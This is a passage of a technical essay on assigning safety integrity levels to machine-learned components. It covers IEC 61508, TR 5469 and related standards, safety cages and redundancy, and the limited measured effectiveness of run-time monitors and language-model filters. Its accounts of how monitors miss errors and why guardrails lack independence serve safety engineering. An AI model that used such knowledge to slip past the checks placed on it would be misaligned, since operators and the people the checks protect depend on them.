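Driverless cars can collect far more experience than a robot cell, and the same rule shows what their mileage can prove. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. Taking 10 as the human rate, and a fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year, the requirements are:

| Claim about fatal accidents (95% confidence) | Miles needed without one | Time for the fleet |
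|---|---|---|
| No more frequent than with human drivers | 300 million | 6 years |
| At least 10 times rarer | 3 billion | 60 years |
| At least 100 times rarer | 30 billion | 600 years |

The lower rows matter because the public may expect more than parity with human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near good enough.

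A clean record over a shorter distance is easy to overrate. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death could still have a true death rate three times that of human drivers. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a better than one in three chance of driving that far without a death.

Mileage is much stronger evidence about common accidents than about rare ones. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes on the same roads, and the fleet has had 60. Allowing for chance, the fleet's expected number could plausibly be anywhere between about 46 and 77, all below 100, so the improvement is real if the comparison is fair. A fair comparison requires the same mix of roads, weather and speeds, and the same definition of an injury crash.

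Deaths may not have fallen by 40% as well, because automated cars may have different kinds of accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi then dragged the pedestrian several yards. A model that handled ordinary traffic well could still make rare mistakes of this kind, and counting minor collisions would be a poor way to predict them.

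Crash rates also depend on the whole vehicle, including its sensors, brakes and the conventional software around the network, and on how other drivers behave. Engineers would need to know how many times the car had to brake for a pedestrian, and how often it failed to without hitting anybody, to turn crash rates into a failure probability for that one safety function. If the operator updates the network every two months, the six years of driving in the first row would cover 36 versions, with only about 8 million miles on each.

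## How do current standards classify learned components?

IEC wrote the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 for software that people specify and program, so it has no requirements for training a model. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, as a first general attempt to fit trained models into functional safety, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it without changes. Engineers who use it sort each AI component by what it does in the system and by whether they have methods to show that it is safe. A technical report contains only guidance, but Ladkin points out that courts and other organisations often treat such documents as the profession's view of good practice.

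### Usage levels and technology classes

The report defines six *usage levels*, and a single robot cell could contain examples of all of them:

| Usage level | What the AI does | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make the function's decisions | A network decides that a person is present and stops the arm |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make those decisions | A network checks the camera lens for dirt |
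| B1 | Helps only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool drafts the code that stops the arm |
| B2 | Helps only during development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool drafts the code that reports faults |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network schedules the arm's work and so changes how often people enter the area |
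| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network counts finished parts on an isolated computer |

Level C also includes AI that provides extra protection not counted in the risk calculation. For example, a network might slow the arm when somebody approaches, while a conventional light curtain provides all the required risk reduction. For diagnostics at level A2, the Bureau of Indian Standards notes that the assessment can depend on how important the diagnosis is. If the lens check is the only way to detect that dirt is blocking the camera's view, a failure to detect the dirt can be as dangerous as a failure to detect a person.

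The other half of the scheme consists of three *technology classes*. They depend on whether engineers can establish the properties that make a safety function dependable:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that fill the gap.
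- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of additional methods that would be.

Combining the two scales gives this table:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

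At level D the class makes no difference, because engineers only have to assure the separation between the AI and the safety function. They might run the AI under a *hypervisor*, a program that isolates systems sharing one computer. The hypervisor is ordinary software, so an assessor can review it without knowing anything about the AI.

From A1 to C, the table also restricts learning to development, while at D a model may continue to learn in service. The Bureau explains that continuous improvement undermines testing because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined.

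For a Class II component, engineers work through three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data and producing outputs. At each stage they choose the properties that matter for the application and derive acceptance criteria for them. For the camera unit, they might require that the training images include crouching workers, that shifting an image slightly does not change the network's output, and that the output arrives in time to stop the arm. The report lists topics to consider, such as transparency, the complexity of the surroundings and resistance to deliberate attacks, but the engineers have to decide which properties their function needs.

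### A regression, a camera and a language model

Suppose the designers of a sealed gas vessel want to estimate its pressure from its temperature. They record both for a few weeks and fit a straight line, p = a + bT. This is *linear regression*, a very simple form of machine learning with two learned parameters. Physics predicts that if the absolute pressure is 2.0 bar at 20 °C, it should rise by about 0.0068 bar per degree and reach 2.6 bar at about 108 °C. An engineer can compare the fitted slope with the predicted one and see immediately if training has gone wrong.

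This regression fits Class I. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, engineers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements if it captures a known scientific relationship transparently and completely enough. They could use the line to cross-check the pressure sensor (A2) or to open the valve (A1), and existing standards would apply in either case. But not every regression is in Class I. If the designers fitted 300 sensor readings to the time until a pump fails, they would get the same kind of formula, but they couldn't check it against a theory of how the readings relate to the failure if they had none.

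The camera unit works at level A1, and its parts fall into different classes. The libraries that multiply and add numbers are conventional code, so they are in Class I. The Bureau considers deep learning models more likely to be in Class II or III. Class II is plausible for the model in the robot cell because the camera, lighting and background stay much the same, and existing standards for person-detecting sensors provide some measurable criteria. Class II is much harder to justify for a pedestrian detector on city streets, even one with an identical network, because its developers cannot describe its surroundings nearly as completely.

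A large language model seems to belong in Class III wherever its output can affect a safety function. Its developers have no list of correct answers for most requests, and they cannot predict which changes of wording will cause an error. The class doesn't matter at level D, so a chatbot that answers questions about holiday allowances on a computer with no connection to the plant needs only that separation.

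Suppose operators ask the language model for pump settings, and its poor suggestions make the pressure reach 2.6 bar more often. This use falls under level C, since the Bureau's example of that level is AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system, and the table offers no adequate methods for it. Ordinary control systems are treated less strictly, because process engineers can assume a high failure rate for them. Engineers could be equally pessimistic about the language model's suggestions, but the table has no entry for that approach.

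Some uses fall outside the table. IEC 61508 recognises three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 offers methods only for AI in the second step. If a technician asks a chatbot how to isolate a machine before repairing it, the answer belongs to the third step, so TR 5469 offers no methods for it, even though a wrong answer could kill the technician.

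### What the classes leave open

Neither scale includes SILs. Engineers still derive the SIL from the hazard and the demands, and a vision network in a SIL 1 function falls in the same cell of the table as one in a SIL 4 function. The two would need very different evidence, because the amount of failure-free testing required grows tenfold with each level. Supplementary methods that suffice at SIL 1 could be far from adequate at SIL 4, so a developer cannot infer a permitted SIL from "Class II".

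The definitions are also somewhat circular. A network is in Class II if suitable supplementary methods exist, so a developer must know whether the methods work before assigning the class. Two assessors could put the same network in different classes if they disagree about a test method. A network could move from Class III to Class II when researchers publish a better method, even though the network hasn't changed. The Bureau of Indian Standards presents the table as an example classification, and the table is more useful for giving people shared terms than for deciding whether a network is acceptable.

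### Ladkin's objection

TR 5469 describes an AI system as combining a *model*, which holds the system's knowledge, and an *algorithm*, which uses the model to produce an output. In the camera unit, the model is the set of trained parameters and the algorithm is the code that applies them to each image. The algorithm contains little knowledge, so TR 5469 treats it much like a software library that engineers can often assure under IEC 61508. Ladkin compares the model to a single-subject oracle that the algorithm consults.

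He argues that this description does not fit *adaptive control*, in which a network helps steer a machine and adjusts the commands as conditions change. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with such a control system. The pilot used the controls as usual, and the system found a combination of control surfaces and engine thrust that would produce the intended movement, even if some surfaces were unavailable.

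The network in such a system is inside the controller, the part that most resembles the report's "algorithm". Engineers cannot treat the controller as a library, because it contains the system's knowledge of how to fly and a wrong command from it could cause a crash. It also outputs commands to the aircraft, whereas the report's algorithm might output a prediction. Ladkin calls this difference irreconcilable.

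The objection is partly about words. As Ladkin acknowledges, the report mentions predictions only as an example of an output. The published text also defines "AI model" very broadly, as a representation of a system, process or data, among other things. Engineers could therefore call the network's parameters the model and the code that runs them the algorithm, wherever the network is in the system. The report does not define "algorithm", so nothing rules this reading out.

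But other parts of TR 5469 better support Ladkin's conclusion that it does not adequately cover adaptive controllers. Some of these controllers continue to adjust their networks during operation. A flight controller makes automatic decisions in a safety-related system, which is level A1, where TR 5469 permits learning only during development. The table therefore does not cover a controller that learns in flight, however engineers draw its diagram.

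Ladkin proposes three terms of his own. A model is *precise* if the questions it answers have definite answers in the real world, *accurate* if its answers match the real ones, and *traceable* if it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies each answer. For example, whether the pressure is above 2.6 bar is a precise question, but whether a medical scan looks normal is a vague one, even though a network's answers may still match those of experts well. To assess a model, engineers would identify the questions it must answer for the rest of the system and argue that it answers them accurately.

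Unlike the report's classes, these terms describe the component itself, so they could help an engineer explain why a network is hard to assure. They do not reduce the evidence required, and an engineer arguing that the camera unit is accurate enough for SIL 2 must still estimate how often it misses people. Ladkin does not settle how to express his properties in terms of risk.

### A specification with requirements

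ISO and IEC are developing the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will include requirements. According to the original proposal for TS 22440, existing general standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology. BSI, the British standards body, says the working group brings together ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI and the IEC committee responsible for functional safety.

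TS 22440 has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part lists three subjects that all the parts cover: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 as for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. A developer would therefore presumably still take the SIL from IEC 61508 or a related standard and use TS 22440 for the additional methods.

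ISO and IEC are still working on the specification. The Serbian standards institute records that a committee vote on Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed the specification as a draft in June. Until the requirements are final, a developer with a Class II component has to negotiate the supplementary methods with an assessor case by case.

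### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring the three classes into the main standard. IEC added definitions for them to its 2025 draft of Part 4, under the name *software technology classes*. Two other parts state in their scope which classes they cover:

| Draft of 2025 | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1, general requirements | Covered | Covered, with the additional requirements of TS 22440 | Not covered, but a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs it |
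| Part 3, software | Covered | Named without a verb | Named without a verb |

Part 1 says fairly clearly that it "does apply" to Class II in combination with TS 22440. The sentence contains a stray "and", which could be left over from an earlier version. Adding a "not" would make little sense, because developers would have no reason to combine additional requirements with a standard that did not apply. The copy that BSI published for comment has the same wording, so a website did not introduce the stray "and".

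The sentence in Part 3 is harder to interpret because IEC writes that the part "does apply" to Class I and then, after a semicolon, only names Classes II and III. Read literally, the sentence could mean that Part 3 applies to all three. The drafters may equally have intended "does not apply" after the semicolon and lost the words during editing.

Other errors in the drafts make it more plausible that words were lost. For the definitions of the classes, Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4, while Part 3 cites clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. Part 4's table of contents lists clause 3.2.17 as the definition of a way to check the output of software tools, so at least one of the references is wrong.

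For Class III, "does not apply" is the more likely meaning. Nobody knows adequate methods for the technology in this class, so it would be strange to apply the software requirements to it without adding any. Part 1 also leaves Class III out of the software it covers. Ladkin reports that colleagues working on the third edition saw no way for deep networks to fulfil Part 3, which also supports this reading. For Class II, the wording of Part 3 leaves the meaning unclear, but a developer could rely on Part 1 and use both the standard and TS 22440.

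Under the note on hardware in Part 1, the concept of a SIL can apply to the processor that runs a Class III network, for example when a manufacturer calculates the processor's rate of dangerous random failures. That SIL does not cover the network, so a function that depends on the network's answers does not reach SIL 2 just because its processor would be good enough for SIL 2.

The third edition does not add methods of its own for trained models. According to IEC's summary, the final Part 1 clarifies its scope with respect to AI, limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis, and otherwise refers to external guidance. IEC's list of changes to Part 3 includes new requirements for regression testing and offline software tools but does not mention the technology classes. Most of the practical content for Class II will therefore have to come from TS 22440. If the third edition is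 published first, it will refer developers to requirements that are not yet final.

IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November, and both parts were still in development immediately afterwards. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association, an industry group, says it expects the new edition in early 2027. The association's dates are not entirely reliable, since it also places the earlier committee vote in 2026, when IEC held it in 2025, but early 2027 would fit a final vote in November. The 2010 edition remains the published standard until the new one is published.

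### Road vehicles

ISO has a separate document for AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800:2024. ISO can publish a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full international standard. PAS 8800 draws on TR 5469, according to the proposal for TS 22440. Simkin (2021) described the draft as covering undesired behaviour caused by functional insufficiencies, systematic faults or random hardware faults. PAS 8800 therefore brings together what ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 mean for a trained model.

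A pedestrian detector gets the same ASIL whether a programmer or a training algorithm produced it, because severity, exposure and controllability are the same in both cases. Difficulty in verifying a learned component neither lowers its ASIL nor automatically raises it.

The methods do change in ISO's PAS 8800, *Road vehicles*. It has one chapter on deriving safety requirements for AI and another on *assurance arguments*, which connect evidence to a claim that the system is safe enough. Developers refine the definition of the input space and use it to make their requirements more specific. For the pedestrian detector, they might start with "detect pedestrians in time to brake" and then specify distances, light levels and postures, including people in wheelchairs. They would then have to use both numerical targets and qualitative reasoning to argue that their data and tests cover the input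 space.

This gives developers more room than the technique tables of ISO 26262 to use evidence that suits a neural network. It also leaves more to the judgement of assessors, who must decide whether an argument is convincing. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) describes the document as more than a patch on conventional methods and argues that most of its technical content would also be useful in other industries. The paper bases this view on the document's design, and a record of vehicles that developers approved with it would be better evidence.

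ISO may expand PAS 8800 into a series. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists February 2026 proposals for PAS 8800-1, on definitions and concepts, and PAS 8800-2, on general requirements.

### Railways and aviation

The European railway software standard EN 50716, *Railway Applications*, comes closer to a cap on AI. A 2026 draft amendment concerns the standard's table of software architecture techniques, which has a row for artificial intelligence and machine learning. For *Basic Integrity*, the grade below SIL 1, the table makes no recommendation for or against these techniques. The working group wants to acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical and add examples of suitable uses. It also plans to clarify that the table is mainly about safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

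The planned guidance is for software outside the SILs, which stay as they are. It could therefore encourage a railway developer to use a neural network to predict when a train door will need maintenance, but it would not help the developer use one in a SIL 2 function that keeps the doors closed while the train is moving.

In aviation, the severity of a failure still determines the development assurance level, from A to E. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds a separate scale in its guidance on machine learning, based on how people and AI share the work. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works with a person, and Level 3 AI acts with much greater independence. These levels do not measure reliability or the severity of a failure. A Level 1 system that displays a suggested landing path could contribute to a fatal accident, and so do far more harm than a Level 3 system that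 adjusts the cabin lights.

EASA's 2024 concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2, and only models that finish learning before approval. It introduces *learning assurance*, a set of objectives for managing data, training and verification where conventional software assurance does not work. Aviation so far keeps its existing safety grades but changes the assurance methods, and for now it limits autonomy and learning in service. The adaptive controller that Ladkin describes would also be outside this guidance if it kept learning in flight.

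A joint committee of the European organisation EUROCAE and the American organisation SAE is preparing a more detailed standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The committee published a statement of concerns about AI in aeronautical systems in 2021. ELISA reports that the committee planned to publish the standard at the end of 2026.

### European product law

EU law mainly affects who has to approve a learned component. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from January 2027, lists products that manufacturers may not certify on their own, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An independent organisation, called a *notified body*, has to assess these components even if the manufacturer has followed all the relevant standards.

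For the camera unit, this would add an outside assessment without changing the required SIL or naming any new test methods. However, the unit may not qualify. Its behaviour came from machine learning, but its parameters no longer change, so one could argue that it is not "self-evolving". That argument would be harder to make if the manufacturer retrained the network every month and installed each new version.

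The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and that product needs a third-party assessment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act sets no failure rate that an engineer could compare with a PFDavg or a PFH.

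The Act also defines "safety component" more broadly than a functional safety engineer would. The term covers components that perform a safety function and components whose failure would endanger people's health or safety. If an AI controller runs the pressure vessel and a separate conventional trip protects it, an engineer would not call the controller a safety function, and it would be at usage level C in TR 5469. The controller could still be a safety component under the Act, because its failure could endanger people near the vessel.

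## Can a conventional safety function carry the level in place of the model?

Engineers who cannot show that a learned model meets a SIL can often assign the level instead to a conventional safety function that limits or overrides the model. Morikawa and Matsubara count this among the most popular measures in functional safety. If the two parts are sufficiently independent, the model no longer counts as safety-related, and the conventional function has to meet the SIL or ASIL that the model would have needed.

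### A robot arm and a laser scanner

Suppose a neural network plans the movements of a robot arm, and the risk assessment calls for SIL 2 to protect people who walk up to it. A safety-rated laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor around the arm and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. If anything is inside a fixed boundary, a safety controller cuts the power to the motors and the brakes lock the joints.

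This is an obstacle detector, so engineers can specify it completely. They calculate the boundary from the stopping time. If people walk at 1.6 metres per second and the scanner, controller and brakes need 0.5 seconds in total, a person covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops. The boundary must be at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand.

People approach the arm every day, so the function is in high-demand mode and is measured by its PFH. With made-up but plausible rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the scanner, 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the controller and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the power switches and brakes, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 band. The network is not included in this sum because, although it may plan a movement through the spot where somebody is standing, the motors have no power to carry it out.

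The sum is valid only if the network cannot weaken the protection. The network must not be able to restore the power, shift the boundary, or drive the arm faster than the designers assumed. If braking takes 0.3 of the 0.5 seconds, it will take about 0.6 seconds at twice the speed, and the person will get almost half a metre closer before the arm stops. The designers therefore also need a conventional speed limit with its own SIL. If the arm could throw a part across the boundary, they would need a fence too.

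The scanner also stops the arm for pallets. With 20 stops a day and two minutes per restart, the cell loses 40 minutes of work a day. Winther and Fredriksen call this kind of loss a reliability problem. They prefer it to a safety problem because it usually requires much less rigorous evidence. They would also let the network keep learning in service, whereas TR 5469 allows that only for AI that cannot affect the safety function.

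### Backups, limits and redundancy

TR 5469 describes three ways to build protection around a model, which designers can use separately or together. One is to switch to a backup, such as an older controller or an off switch, when a monitor detects a problem. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, the monitor can check the model's inputs, outputs or internal values. Winther and Fredriksen add that it can check the equipment itself, which gives the model the most freedom because the monitor intervenes only at the last moment.

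Suppose a network controls the pressure in the vessel whose trip opens at 2.6 bar, and a monitor returns control to the old controller at 2.3 bar. If the pressure can rise by at most 0.1 bar a minute, the old controller has at least three minutes to act before the trip opens. If a runaway reaction could raise the pressure by 0.3 bar in a second, the switch would be useless.

With a separate trip, the switch only has to prevent unnecessary shutdowns. Without one, Winther and Fredriksen require the developers to prove that the monitor will hand over control before the vessel becomes unsafe, that the old controller can then keep it safe, and that neither the network nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

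Designers can also leave the model in control but have a conventional supervisor confine it to safe actions, an arrangement sometimes called a *safety cage*. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

Limits that are too simple can destroy the benefit of the model. The Bureau warns that the model may end up behaving just like the limiter. Suppose the robot arm must not cross a certain line and can brake at 5 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, it needs 0.1 metres to stop from 1 m/s and 0.4 metres from 2 m/s. If it sometimes works 0.1 metres from the line, a fixed speed limit has to be 1 m/s everywhere, however well the network could plan faster movements. A better supervisor compares the remaining distance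 d with the stopping distance at the current speed v and braking rate a, and intervenes only when:

d < v² / (2a)

The arm can then move at 2 m/s whenever it is more than 0.4 metres from the line. Control engineers use *barrier functions* to derive such conditions for more complicated machines. These limits are usually still somewhat cautious because they have to hold in the worst case.

The remaining option is redundancy, in which several models do the same task and the system combines their answers, for example by a vote. The Bureau recommends making the models as different as possible, with separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using at least three models, each able to detect its own faults and switch itself off. However, each model is still a learned component. Morikawa and Matsubara know of only one method that lowers the level each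 model needs, and it comes from the car industry.

### Splitting an ASIL

That method is *ASIL decomposition*, in which developers divide a safety requirement between redundant elements. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a requirement normally inherits the highest ASIL of the safety goals it serves. Developers may use lower levels if each of two elements could satisfy the requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. No Magic, a maker of engineering software, lists the permitted pairs:

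| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |

The letter in brackets is the original level. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels in each pair add up to the original level.

Suppose a network steers a car to keep it in its lane, and the hazard is a sudden sharp turn at motorway speed, rated ASIL D. The designers could develop two different programs to ASIL B, the B(D) + B(D) split, and run them on separate computers, each capping the steering force at a level any driver can overcome. The network could not replace either program, because ASIL B still requires methods that depend on a specification or on readable code.

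D(D) + QM(D) suits the network better. One limiter meets all the ASIL D requirements, and the network needs only ordinary quality management. This split doesn't reduce the rigour required, but it lets developers apply that rigour to a short program they can specify and review.

*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if the elements are not sufficiently independent, both inherit the original level, so the network must meet ASIL D again. A network that shares a processor with the limiter might use so much computing time that the limiter cannot run. The failure of a shared power supply could disable both at once. Developers have to look for such links in an analysis of *dependent failures*, which ISO (2018) covers in the same part of ISO 26262 as decomposition.

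*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), which draws on experience helping to develop the standard, reports that companies have applied the method in ways that don't always match its intent. Decomposition is meant for systematic failures and does not relax the requirements for random hardware failures. Splitting the software of two cheap sensors into B(D) and B(D) therefore isn't enough for the sensors to meet the hardware targets of ASIL D.

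### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose a model misses one case in 100 and its monitor misses one in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss one case in 100,000. But suppose a tenth of the monitor's misses have a cause that also makes the model miss, such as low sun shining into a camera they share. If p is the model's miss rate, q the monitor's and β the shared fraction, then:

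both miss = βq + (1 − β)pq = 0.0001 + 0.000009 = 0.000109

Both now miss about 11 cases in 100,000, eleven times as many as before. Making the model ten times better would barely help, because about 10 of the 11 come from the shared cause.

The effect on the monitor's grade is just as large. In 100,000 cases the model misses 1,000, and the monitor is needed only in those. If such demands are rare enough for low-demand mode, the monitor's results are:

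| Monitor's misses that share a cause with the model's | Both miss, per 100,000 cases | Monitor's failure probability when needed | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 | SIL 2 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.011 | SIL 1 |
| All | 100 | 0.1 | None |

A test on ordinary cases would give a miss rate of one in 1,000 in every row. To find the monitor's real value, testers have to try it on the cases the model misses. The laser scanner largely avoids this problem because it has its own sensor and no training data, and must respond to every person who approaches, whatever the network does.

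Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that two systems fail independently, although tests can support modest confidence in independence or show that the failures are related. By the zero-failure rule, showing that both systems miss the same case less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 cases without a joint miss. There is little reason to expect full independence, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

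### When no simple check or safe state exists

The scanner works because it only has to detect whether something is there, which is easy. A car in city traffic has harder tasks, such as recognizing a pedestrian, and no simple check exists for that. A conventional supervisor could compare the car's planned path with the list of objects that the network has detected, but if the network has missed a pedestrian, the supervisor will approve a path that hits that person.

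The supervisor could use radar instead and brake for any solid object ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could assure such a supervisor by conventional means, but it would be crude. It might brake hard for a cardboard box that the network had correctly judged harmless. It would also protect only against forward collisions. They cite tests in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

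Bloomfield and Rushby also give the opposite view, that a guard need not interpret every situation, because in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. They suggest several conventional guards, each for a narrow situation such as dense traffic or an open highway. They would also add a learned safety system that avoids trouble earlier, for example by changing lanes, so that the crude guards rarely have to act. The assurance would depend only on the conventional guards. Nuclear plants have a similar sequence, in which a limitation system is meant to keep the reactor within safe bounds before the shutdown system has to act.

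Sometimes it is easier to change the system's surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it would not need a sophisticated AI-based perception system. Winther and Fredriksen propose laying a cable under the road that simple sensors could follow to keep a car in its lane. This would be more practical in a port or a mine than on every public road.

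Even a guard that detects the danger needs a safe state to switch to. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out a tacit assumption in the standard that a vehicle is safe once a faulty function is switched off. A driverless car in the fast lane of a motorway has to keep steering until it can stop somewhere safe. Its backup therefore needs to perceive the road too, so adding the backup doesn't avoid the problem of assuring perception.

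### How well learned monitors work

Where conventional checks are not enough, developers can add a *run-time monitor* that estimates during operation whether the model is likely to be wrong. Many of these monitors also learn from data. Some look for inputs unlike the training data, and others for unusual values inside the model.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. On 2,212 synthetic test images, the network was wrong about 20% of the time. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the planned approach. Another checked properties of the image such as brightness, and the third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections. Their published results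 give these percentages:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Network's errors caught | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Approach position | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Internal values | 11% | 20% | 18% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 18% |

Together the monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught almost half of the errors, but rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. An aircraft using them would lose two images in five, and the rest would be only slightly more reliable. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories and applied a strict test of whether the network was right, so better-designed monitors may improve on these results.

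The experiments also used distorted images. Under the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of them, and the monitor for image properties caught every error by rejecting every image. Under a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39%, and the same monitor caught only about one error in six.

A monitor can do much better if developers train it on the model's own mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) for a network that detects people in photographs. Their monitor compares the network's internal description of a photograph with one from a separate, general-purpose image model, and rejects the photograph if the two differ too much. They set the threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate.

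Without the monitor, the network found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs, compared with 84.5% in the photographs the monitor accepted. Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%, because many of the pictures where the network misses someone look familiar.

The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of picture. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unusual kinds of picture, including sketches and paintings, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for new kinds of picture too, which contradicts its own results.

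The network missed 15.5% of the people even in the ordinary photographs that the monitor accepted. This is a rate per person in single pictures, not a PFDavg, but it doesn't support a SIL. The monitor is also a learned component, so assigning the SIL to it would raise the same problem for another network.

### Filters around language models

Suppose a language model controls a pump by sending pressure settings to the control system. A short conventional program could reject any setting above 2.3 bar, any increase faster than 0.1 bar a minute and any command to equipment that is not on an approved list. Engineers can specify this program completely and grade it like any other safety function, because it compares numbers with fixed limits and names with a fixed list. It works the same way however the model arrived at its command.

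Such a filter only covers hazards that the engineers have expressed as limits. It would accept a setting of 1 bar even if the process needed 2 bar to stay cool. The engineers also have to make sure the pump is safe after a rejected command, which is easier than defining a safe state for a chat service.

A filter on advice has to block dangerous answers and let correct ones through based on their meaning. If a technician asks how to isolate a machine before repairing it, a correct instruction and a dangerous one may contain the same words in a different order. Engineers could assign a safety integrity level to a program that blocks certain words, but the level would cover only the blocking of those words. Developers therefore often classify the answers with a second trained model, which is also a learned component. If it is built on the same language model as the one it checks, the failure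 calculation has to include causes the two share.

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these internal guardrails can help, but find it hard to argue that the guardrails are independent of the model or different from it. They prefer external checks, although they expect only weak assurance from a check that relies on AI. A general-purpose filter also lacks context. For example, when someone asks a model to rewrite a text, the filter may be unable to distinguish a user improving their own writing from one disguising plagiarism.

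For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby want model developers to provide interfaces that let each application's builders attach their own checks. The builders know what the application is for and which hazards it creates. A medical advice service, for instance, doesn't need to query its language model about chemical weapons, so its builders can make such queries impossible.

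## Can a generative AI service be given a safety integrity level?

Engineers can give a SIL to a filter that rejects pump settings above 2.3 bar, because they can specify everything it does. This is harder for the generative AI service behind the filter. Engineers would first have to assign the service a level, stating how dependable it needs to be, and then show that it reaches that level. Showing this is difficult for any learned model, and for a generative service it is also doubtful that engineers can assign a level in the first place.

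### The black-box argument

Braband and Schäbe argue that the first step, determining which SIL a control system needs, poses no problem. A control system receives information from sensors and operates actuators that act on the equipment. The analyst asks what would happen if the system acted wrongly and what other protection exists. Neither question concerns the technology, so the analyst can treat the system as a black box. If a relay system would need SIL 2, a neural network in the same place needs SIL 2 as well. Only the rules for assessing whether it achieves SIL 2 may differ.

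In their view, a nursing robot that gives out medicine or carries patients surely needs a SIL, and so does an autonomous driving system. Whether speech and face recognition need one depends on how the result is used, such as which functions a recognised face activates. An assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it.

This argument seems right for control systems, and it means a developer cannot escape a level by pointing out that nobody understands the network. But it assumes that the system has sensors, actuators and equipment to control. A chatbot's output goes to a person, who may ignore it, misread it or act on it a month later. On Braband and Schäbe's list, a chatbot would probably count as an assistance system, because the user can always override it. That only protects users who can recognise a wrong answer. An engineer who asks for a bolt's tightening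 torque can check the answer in a manual, but a parent who asks how much of a medicine a two-year-old can take may not know enough to notice a wrong dose.

### What a SIL presupposes

Three services show how far the argument applies: a general chatbot, a service that gives medical advice to the public, and a household robot whose language model turns spoken commands into movements.

| What a SIL presupposes | General chatbot | Medical advice chatbot | Language model commanding a robot |
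|---|---|---|---|
| Identified equipment | None | None; the advice acts through the patient | The robot |
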